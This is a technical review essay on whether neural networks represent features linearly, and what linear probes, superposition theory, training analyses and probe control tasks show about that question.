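# Is linearity the right assumption for interpreting neural networks? The evidence from linear probes, distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders

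## What it means for a network to represent something linearly

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. A language model, for example, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is called an activation vector or hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running activation vector called the residual stream. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers encode and how the network uses them. Much of this research assumes, roughly, that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, so that the further a vector extends in that direction, the more of the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

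*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis as grounds for using linear tools but don't test it. Three such tools have had wide success. A linear probe predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of the activations. Distributed alignment search looks for a linear subspace of activation space that acts as a variable in a proposed algorithm. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

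A feature is a property of the input that a network may encode, such as whether a review is positive or which day of the week a sentence mentions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so it exists whether or not any network encodes it. Other researchers use the word for a component inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the subspaces that distributed alignment search learns and to the output dimensions of sparse autoencoders. The choice of definition matters because if a feature is by definition a direction in the activations, no experiment could count against the claim that networks represent features as directions.

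### Scaling and addition

The best-known example of a linear representation comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to single words. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, man is (1, 1), woman is (1, 4), king is (6, 1) and queen is (6, 4). Subtracting man from woman gives (0, 3), and adding (0, 3) to king gives queen. The two pairs share a gender direction, which runs along the second coordinate. A royalty direction runs along the first, since adding (5, 0) to man gives king and adding it to woman gives queen. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane.

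Real embeddings follow this arithmetic only approximately, and not for every relation. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe word embeddings reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test of this type, but under 30% in a larger benchmark. Even in this founding example, how well the arithmetic works depends a good deal on the words tested.

The modern version of the hypothesis dates from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which describes networks as representing features of the input as directions in activation space and adds that this "isn't a trivial claim". In its definition, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is active. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, argued in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that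 this definition combines two different claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and Olah proposed reserving the word "linear" for that.

Linearity in the mathematical sense has two properties, scaling and addition. When a feature grows more intense, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction. If mild happiness contributes (2, 1), happiness three times as strong contributes (6, 3). The vector for a text with two features is the sum of their separate contributions. If being in French contributes (0, 4), a mildly happy French text has the vector (2, 5).

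Olah cared much more about whether features add and scale than about whether they are one-dimensional. Most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features needed several dimensions. But if features didn't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink questions as basic as how to interpret a network's weights.

### Four cases

Much of the dispute over linearity turns on which encodings the word covers, so it helps to have a few in view, with numbers.

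Everyone in the debate calls a representation linear when it lies along a single direction and scales with the feature's strength. For example, if positive sentiment points along (0.6, 0.8), a lukewarm review with strength 1 contributes (0.6, 0.8) to the network's activation, and a glowing one with strength 3 contributes (1.8, 2.4).

A representation can also occupy a flat subspace of several dimensions. If latitude runs along the first of three coordinates and longitude along the second, Paris is (49, 2, 0), Nairobi is (−1, 37, 0), and places spread out over a plane. Nearly everyone calls this linear too, if only because it splits into two one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of splitting precise. It defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides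 it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of independent parts.

The map might still fail a strict reading of Olah's definition, because doubling the vector for Paris gives latitude 98, which doesn't exist, rather than Paris at a higher intensity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "value-coding" for features whose position along a direction encodes a concrete value, and treats them as a possible exception to mathematical linearity.

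The contested case is a curve inside a flat subspace. Place the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). All seven points lie in one plane, but the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, since it is 0.62 for both. The second differs for every day but puts the days out of order, with Thursday (0.43) between Monday (0) and Tuesday (0.78). The coordinates also depend on each other, since fixing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models.

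The circle is not linear if "linear" means one-dimensional, but it can be on Olah's definition. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray makes "Tuesday" more intense, and only a change of angle changes the day. This definition still excludes some curves. A spiral that passed through both (1, 0) and (2, 0) would fail because it would give one ray two meanings. Engels and colleagues accept the distinction in a footnote, where they say their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. So a researcher who reports a non-linear feature and a critic who replies that the hypothesis is unaffected may agree on all the facts and just define "linear" differently.

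It is less clear that a representation is linear when it stores two features along the same line. Suppose a network has to remember two letters in order, each of them A or B, using a single number. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and let the network add the first letter's value to a tenth of the second's. Then AA is 1.1, AB is 0.9, BA is −0.9 and BB is −1.1. The sign gives the first letter, but no single threshold gives the second, because AB falls between BA and AA, which both end in A. If the four sequences are equally common, the best threshold gets the second letter right 75% of the time. To recover it reliably, one has to identify the first letter, subtract its contribution and look at the sign of what is left. Because both letters lie along the same line, no subspace holds one without the other.

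Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a richer version of this scheme in small recurrent networks, which they called an onion representation. This representation violates scaling because shrinking "A in first place" by a factor of ten produces "A in second place" rather than a weaker "A in first place". They explicitly challenged the claim about directions, which Olah had also thought more important, rather than the claim about one-dimensionality.

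### The strong and the weak hypothesis

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis by how many features they cover. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. The strong version is that they represent all or the vast majority of them that way. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative. A long list of linear examples is little evidence for the strong version, because researchers who look for linear features will tend to collect the cases that fit.

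The difference matters for one proposed way to check that an AI system is safe, which is to list all its features and inspect each one. If a substantial share of what the network represents is in some format other than directions, the list will be incomplete however long it gets. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". But the objection Smith by then considered fatal was to a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand. Smith remained sceptical that directions are a general format, but was less confident about this.

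Hardly anything could refute the weak hypothesis. If no direction captures a given feature, a defender can reply, as Lee and colleagues put it, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Successes with particular features don't establish a general law either, because evidence about one feature doesn't carry over to another, even when the two share a name. For example, one team has studied gender as the step from "king" to "queen", while another has studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. Evidence is also hard to accumulate over time. Physicists can study the same universe for years, but a language model goes out of date and its successor has a new activation space.

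Csordás and colleagues offered a small recurrent network that repeats random letters as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, on the view that one counterexample should be enough to refute it. But Smith's strong version includes "the vast majority" in a parenthesis, which Lee and colleagues drop when they restate it with "all". The network refutes a claim about all features of all networks, but it does little to weaken a claim about the vast majority of features in large language models. Arguing against that weaker claim requires an estimate of how common exceptions are, which in turn requires a way to list a network's features.

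### One feature at a time

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking whether "the" hypothesis is true. A claim about linearity should name a model M, a location l inside it (usually a layer), a feature f and a distribution of inputs D. Write h(x) for the activation vector that M computes at l on input x, and y(x) for the true value of the feature. Then M linearly represents f at l if there are a matrix W and an offset b for which

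E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over inputs from D, the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the condition is that some linear classifier reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε.

Changing any item in the specification can change whether a representation counts as linear. The choice of feature made a large difference in work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99% when the probes classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly.

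The inequality covers only what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation, meaning that a linear function can extract the information from the activations. Their definition adds a condition for whether the network uses that information. If a researcher changes the feature's value inside h(x), the network's output must change as it would if the feature itself had been different. A probe can establish formation but not use, since information may be present in an activation vector without affecting anything downstream.

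This is a clear improvement on arguing over "some features", but the formation condition only tests readout. It doesn't cover scaling or addition, and it can give opposite results for the same geometry. In the circle of days, if y(x) is one of seven labels, a linear classifier can score each day by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that day's point. The correct day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so the classifier is never wrong. But if y(x) is the day's number from 0 to 6, no weighted sum of the two coordinates can reproduce it, because a weighted sum that rises along one side of the circle must fall along the other.

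### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear storage from linear readout, whereas Elhage and colleagues wrote as if the first implied the second. A network stores features linearly if its activation vector is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where z₁ is the value of the first feature and a₁ is its representation vector. The first feature is linearly accessible if there is also a probe vector b₁ whose dot product with the activation vector equals z₁, up to a small error.

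The representation vector and the probe vector can point in different directions. In an example adapted from their paper, "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 then has the activation vector 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). Its dot product with cat's representation vector is 5 instead of 2, because happy adds 3 to the first coordinate. The probe vector (1, −1) gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2. It removes happy's contribution because it is perpendicular to happy's representation vector.

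With a third feature the two properties come apart. Add "French" at (0, 1), so that happy lies exactly between cat and French, and suppose that only one feature is ever active at a time. The network still stores all three linearly, and a simple rule recovers them: if the two coordinates are equal, the text is happy. But a linear probe for cat would have to return 1 on (1, 0), 0 on (0, 1) and 0 on (1, 1), and the third number is bound to be the sum of the first two. Linear storage is there and linear accessibility is not. (The two-letter code is another instance. It is a sum of the vectors +1 or −1 for the first letter and +0.1 or −0.1 for the second, so it satisfies the storage equation, which doesn't forbid two features from sharing a direction.)

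This example packs in more features than there are dimensions, which is known as superposition. Garg and colleagues worked out how many neurons a layer needs to store features this way when they are read out linearly. Suppose a layer has to store m features, of which at most k are active at once. The number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to k with a non-linear decoder, but roughly as k squared with linear probes, so doubling k roughly quadruples the size of layer that linear probes need. In both cases the number grows only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons.

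Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by describing the same network in different coordinates. Suppose the new coordinates double the first number of every activation vector. A displacement, such as the step from king to queen, changes in the same way as the vectors, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) has to change to (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same answers. Displacements and probes are therefore different mathematical objects, although both are lists of two numbers here, and evidence about one isn't automatically evidence about the other. Yao and colleagues count at least four hypotheses that go by the name "linear representation hypothesis", which concern displacements, decoding, superposition and subspaces.

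### Whose preference for linearity?

An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that doesn't come from the data. Both networks and interpretability methods can have one. A network may be biased towards linear representations because of its architecture or the way it learns. An interpretability method is biased because it can express only some solutions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations. Distributed alignment search, in its standard form, can only rotate the activation space and select a linear subspace of it. A sparse autoencoder can only reconstruct activations as a weighted sum of directions, and whatever that sum doesn't capture becomes reconstruction error.

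When a method that assumes linearity succeeds, the network may have arranged its features along directions, as the hypothesis says. But the method may instead have found only the part of a more complicated representation that a direction can capture, or a direction that predicts the feature but that the network doesn't use. Lee and colleagues point out that if nobody has tried a non-linear alternative, nobody can rule out that it would have worked better. How strongly a method's success supports linearity therefore depends on how easily the method could have succeeded if the network's representations were not linear.

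## Why transformers might favour linear representations

The success of a linear method would be stronger evidence for linearity if there were independent reasons to expect transformers to store information linearly. Researchers have looked for such reasons in the architecture, the training objective and the training data.

### Reading and writing the residual stream

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step, each part begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix of learned weights and ends by adding its output to the stream. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive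 ones unchanged.

Suppose an earlier layer represents positive sentiment along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) receives an input of 1 for a lukewarm review and 3 for a glowing one. With a bias of −2, it responds only to the glowing review, using the feature without a separate decoding step.

The non-linear code, which stores two letters in one number, takes more work to read. No single ReLU neuron can respond to the second letter alone, because the neuron's output can only rise or only fall as the number grows, while the second letter alternates between B and A. Subtracting the first letter's contribution takes two ReLU neurons, and the result is available only to the next layer.

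*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) makes the general argument and gives two other reasons to expect linearity. A neuron that matches a template naturally produces a linear feature, because its output rises with the quality of the match. Linear features may also generalise better, because a neuron that has learned to respond to a direction will still respond to it in new combinations with other features.

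The argument is plausible but narrower than it looks. It favours any format that can be read with a weighted sum, including the circle of days, where a different weighted sum picks out each day. It also applies only to features that the next layer uses. Elhage and colleagues accepted that a network might compress information non-linearly to save room in the residual stream, then unpack it many layers later.

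They worked out what such a scheme could look like. To pack two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t, choose a whole number Z and set

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, the values x = 0.73 and y = 0.4 give t = 0.74. The first decimal place of t gives x to one digit, and the rest gives y. A network can't compute the rounding exactly, because rounding jumps from one value to the next, but it can approximate the jumps with steep slopes. Even with Z as low as 3 and fairly gentle slopes, the scheme had a smaller reconstruction error than keeping only x or only the average of x and y. But by their count it needed about 36 neurons for packing and unpacking before it beat linear compression.

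Elhage and colleagues also suspected that schemes like this would be hard to learn with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. They expected linear storage to be the better trade-off in large models, though they called this "just intuition". In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, however, small recurrent networks learned a non-linear code, so gradient descent can at least sometimes find one.

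### Superposition and its limits

Linear storage is more useful because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, but two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. If both have length 1, their dot product typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions.

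The overlaps cause interference. Suppose 50 features are active in a text, each with strength 1, and a linear probe tests for another feature that is absent. Each active feature shifts the probe's reading up or down by about 0.016. These shifts partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of active features and comes to about √(50/4096) ≈ 0.11. The reading should be 0 for an absent feature and 1 for a present one. With a threshold of 0.5, interference would make an absent feature appear present about three times in a million.

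Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment can't show whether training favours linear storage, though, because the compression step was a single matrix multiplication, which made non-linear storage impossible.

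The figure of 0.11 describes a typical text. If all 50 overlaps happened to have the same sign, they would add up to 50/64 ≈ 0.78, and the probe would report a feature that isn't there. The capacity results of Garg and colleagues, for m features of which at most k are active at once, concern layers that avoid such errors on every input. In full, and up to constant factors that depend on the error one will tolerate, the bounds are:

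| How features are read | Enough neurons | Neurons any scheme needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linearly | k log(m/k) | – |
| Linearly | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The bound for non-linear reading is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals with few non-zero entries. The k² in the sufficient bound for linear reading comes from the worst case, where k features all interfere in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε in that case, each overlap must be smaller than ε/k. Making all the overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (k/ε)² log m.

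With 4,096 dimensions, a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the construction in the proof by Garg and colleagues guarantees correct readings only when about four features or fewer are active. Extending the guarantee to 50 active features would take roughly 550,000 dimensions. Better ways of arranging the features might do more with the same width, but a model of ordinary width that keeps 50 features active probably relies on the combinations that cause incorrect readings being rare.

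Garg and colleagues also proved that, for features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't improve how capacity scales. A neuron in the next layer computes exactly what this extended probe does, so the more demanding bound applies to anything that a single neuron reads. Non-linear reading therefore allows greater capacity, although linear reading is more convenient.

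### What training does to the last layer

The architecture makes linear features cheap to read, but that doesn't show that training produces them. The last layer is the easiest place to study this. A language model gives each token y a score, which is the dot product of the final activation vector λ(x) for the text x with an "unembedding" vector γ(y). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, this means that

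Pr(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) ).

It follows that the log-odds between two tokens are linear in the activation vector. For example, the logarithm of Pr(queen | x) / Pr(king | x) is λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). So a linear probe can read the log-odds between any two next tokens from the last layer, regardless of how the earlier layers produced the activation vector.

Park, Choe and Veitch built a theory of concepts on this formula. They defined a concept such as gender by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept. If the steps from king to queen, from man to woman and so on all point the same way, the concept has a direction in the unembedding space. They then showed that, with a suitable definition of angles, this direction yields both a linear probe for the concept and a steering vector. Adding the steering vector to λ(x) changes the concept's probability without affecting concepts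 that can vary independently of it. The theory connects several meanings of "linear representation", but it doesn't explain why the steps should be parallel. It also covers only two-valued concepts with single-token pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept with no such pairs.

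*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why the steps are parallel. In its simplified model of language, every concept has two possible values, and every combination of values has its own token. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

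Their first theorem concerns the statistics of the data. Suppose the model gives the same log-odds of female to male for rulers as for commoners in every text that leaves gender open. Then the step from king to queen and the step from man to woman have the same dot product with each of those texts' activation vectors, so the two steps are identical within the subspace those vectors span. The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent and the model has learned their probabilities correctly, but real concepts are rarely independent. For example, the odds of being female differ between rulers and nurses in most text.

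Jiang and colleagues therefore turned to gradient descent. When the text makes clear that the next word is female, "king" should have probability zero. Softmax gives exactly zero only if the gap between the scores for "king" and "queen" is infinite, so training keeps lengthening the vector from "king" to "queen" along the direction that best separates female texts from male ones. Training on the same texts also lengthens the vector from "man" to "woman" along this direction, so the two vectors become more closely aligned. In the limit, their cosine similarity reaches 1, the value for vectors that point the same way.

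The proof covers one concept at a time, with a simplified loss and fixed activation vectors. A further theorem allows the activation vectors to be trained too, but assumes that all the relevant vectors start perpendicular and equally long. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) showed that gradient descent matches differences between scores to log-odds, again with fixed activation vectors.

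In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found that the directions for matching concepts had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and nearly 1, even though the concepts were not independent. In the language model LLaMA-2, the directions for matching concepts were more similar than those for unrelated ones, but less similar than in the simulations. One explanation Jiang and colleagues offer is that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. Their theorems can't show whether this is right, because they cover only concepts with two values, which have only one step to represent. They don't predict how a model should arrange a concept with more values, such as the days of the week.

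### The middle-layer puzzle

Lee and colleagues object that these theorems apply only to the vector just before the unembedding, so they can't justify linear methods at earlier layers. Experiments also tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and steering for sentiment worked best in middle layers and got worse towards the end. Probes for time and place stopped improving about halfway through. For a set of behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, the 15th layer of a 28-layer model worked best. The non-linear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory should be strongest.

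The theorems and these experiments can both be right, because the theorems concern properties of the next token, whereas most of the experiments concern properties of the text so far. Once a model has used the sentiment of a review to choose its next word, training may no longer reward keeping that sentiment easy to read. But if that is the explanation, the theorems don't support a probe for truthfulness at layer 15. Lee and colleagues treat the pattern as an open problem.

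Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer a theorem, Invariant Subspace Necessity, that would cover earlier layers too. It concerns "linear interfaces", where information passes through a matrix with no activation function. Examples are the unembedding and the matrix in each attention head that determines what the head copies between positions. According to the theorem, any feature that a model communicates through a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context.

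In their proof, Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and if, in every context, a weighted sum of the interface's output recovers the feature's value or some function of it. It follows that there is a vector w whose dot product with the activation vector depends only on the feature's value. If the feature is the country a text is about, the activation vectors for two texts about France have the same dot product with w, though they can differ in any direction perpendicular to it.

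However, the definition already assumes linear decoding. The theorem shows that a feature has a fixed direction if a linear function can decode it in every context, but not that the features transformers use are of this kind. It therefore can't establish that the architecture makes linear representations necessary. Saurez and colleagues themselves exclude features that act non-linearly, for instance by controlling which positions a head attends to.

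In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the vectors for the names of countries with those for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of attention heads, the vector for a country's name was on average more similar to those for descriptions of that country than to those for descriptions of others. This is evidence that names and descriptions share directions, but not that they must.

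They also trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. So when a non-linear component reads the representation, training doesn't reliably make it linear. Saurez and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, since a linear unembedding would have ruled out the non-linear solution. But every transformer layer contains an MLP that reads the residual stream, so the result also suggests that a middle layer could hold a feature in a form that no linear probe can read but the next MLP can use. An experiment on one small network can't establish whether this happens in large language models.

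### How often the training data repeat a fact

Any explanation must account for differences between features as well as between layers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by a single linear map plus a constant. The map takes the subject's activation vector at a middle layer to the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's vector, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if such edits worked more than 90% of the time.

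The success of the edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training data. Relations became almost perfectly linear once their subjects and answers had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

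Rare facts can be an exception. OLMo-7B named the constellation that a star belongs to with 84% accuracy, but edits using a linear map worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model evidently knew many of the answers even though no single linear map covered the relation. Only two of the 24 relations had accuracy far above their linearity score, and both were rare in the data.

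Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain the models with different frequencies, so their result is a correlation, and it comes from three models. The thresholds also concern maps from one vector to another, and a feature such as sentiment might behave differently. But if the pattern holds more widely, the well-known concepts that researchers like to test are the most likely to look linear, and a collection of such examples would make the rest of the model seem more linear than it is.

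### Depth, initialisation and activation functions

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed how linearity develops during training, using a measure they call abstraction. For example, if a network is given images of red and blue squares and circles, subtracting its average representation of circles from its average representation of squares gives one vector for red shapes and another for blue shapes. The abstraction score α is the cosine similarity of these two vectors, so it is 1 if shape has the same direction in both colours.

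For a two-layer network without activation functions, they solved the training process exactly. The score ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how strongly the input vectors vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone. The quantity ν_y measures the same for the target outputs. If both are 0.25, the final score is 0.6. If the targets depend on shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the score is 1, whatever the value of νₓ.

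Networks initialised with very small weights come close to a score of 1 and stay there for a long time, even if their final score is lower. Depth raises the final score whenever the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Yang and colleagues found the predicted effects of depth and initialisation in small image networks, even though these networks don't meet the theory's assumptions.

With ReLU, the final score depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, so a perfect score is no longer guaranteed even when ν_y is 0. The erf function, which is smoother and levels off at both ends, gives results close to those of the linear network. Yang and colleagues proved that neither function can raise a positive score, so representations are at least as abstract just before the activation function as just after it.

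They tested this idea on the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the activation function from the MLP just before the vectors they measured. The score rose for all 18 concepts, each a pair of languages such as English and Spanish. Linear probes generalised at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

The theory describes a much simpler system than a language model. It models two concepts and assumes a squared-error loss and an output layer that is always optimal for the current representation. The version with activation functions covers only two-layer networks of infinite width. The theory also doesn't solve the middle-layer puzzle. In its deep version, which has no activation functions, abstraction moves steadily from its level in the inputs to its level in the final layer, so it can't peak in between.

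### Proof, measurement and intuition

The capacity bounds and the linearity of next-token log-odds at the last layer have been proved. Proofs that concept directions align during training exist only for models far simpler than a transformer. Researchers have found experimentally that linear structure is clearest in middle layers and that common facts are represented more linearly than rare ones, but neither finding has an agreed explanation.

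The argument for linearity depends mainly on the claim that non-linear codes are too inefficient, or too hard to learn, for large transformers to use them widely. This claim is still an intuition, but Elhage and colleagues suggested testing it by training networks with several layers on each side of a very narrow bottleneck and seeing whether they pack features non-linearly. For now, there is good reason to expect that many features are linear, especially those that the next layer uses directly, but much less reason to assume without checking that a particular feature in a particular middle layer is linear.

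## Linear probes: what reading a feature off the activations shows

A linear probe tests whether a feature is linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations recovers its value. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher runs several thousand labelled sentences through a network and saves each word's activation vector h at one layer. The network itself doesn't change. The probe computes

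softmax(Wh + b),

where W has a row of weights for each label and b has a constant for each label. Suppose the row for "noun" is (2, −1), the row for "verb" is (−1, 1) and both constants are 0. A word with h = (3, 1) then scores 5 as a noun and −2 as a verb, which softmax turns into a 99.9% probability of "noun". Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen.

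For yes-or-no features, researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why researchers keep probes simple

A small MLP is a more powerful probe, with one or more hidden layers between the activations and the labels. It can find features that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute the answer itself. If an early layer preserves the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, whether or not the network ever computes the answer.

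*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compared probes on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use. MLP probes for properties such as volatility reached 91–99% accuracy at the embedding layer, before the network had processed anything, and their accuracy barely changed after that. Linear probes improved only after the network's own MLP had processed the data. The MLP probes were calculating volatility themselves from the raw numbers, whereas the linear probes showed where the network put it into a form that its linear output layer could read.

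A similar check is to give the same probe an input that no network has processed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations such as "left of". In the early layers, an MLP probe did better than a linear one, scoring up to 0.214. But the same kind of MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption, and a linear probe scored 0.359 on that list. The MLP's advantage in the early layers is therefore weak evidence about CLIP.

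### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from what the probe itself learns. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition and "run" as an adjective. Nothing in a network's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

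They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, using 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so simple probes need a control too. Dropout, the usual way to keep a probe from overfitting, did not reliably improve the MLPs' selectivity.

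The MLP did better than a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the bilinear probe. MLPs were still the most accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe probably could not extract some information about syntax.

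Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer but about 65% at its second, because the second layer makes it harder to tell which word is which. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questioned the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. Still, the control task can expose real mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe appeared to recover the colours of objects from all six language models tested, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but it scored 88–99% on the control task.

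### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that there is no principled reason to prefer weak probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations R contain about a property T, the natural quantity is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can't use more information than the activations contain, so it leaves at least H(T | R) of uncertainty. Subtracting the uncertainty it leaves from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best MLP probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits, so the activations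 contained at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the idea that a probe is cheating if it memorises, since learning words is largely memorisation. They saw no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

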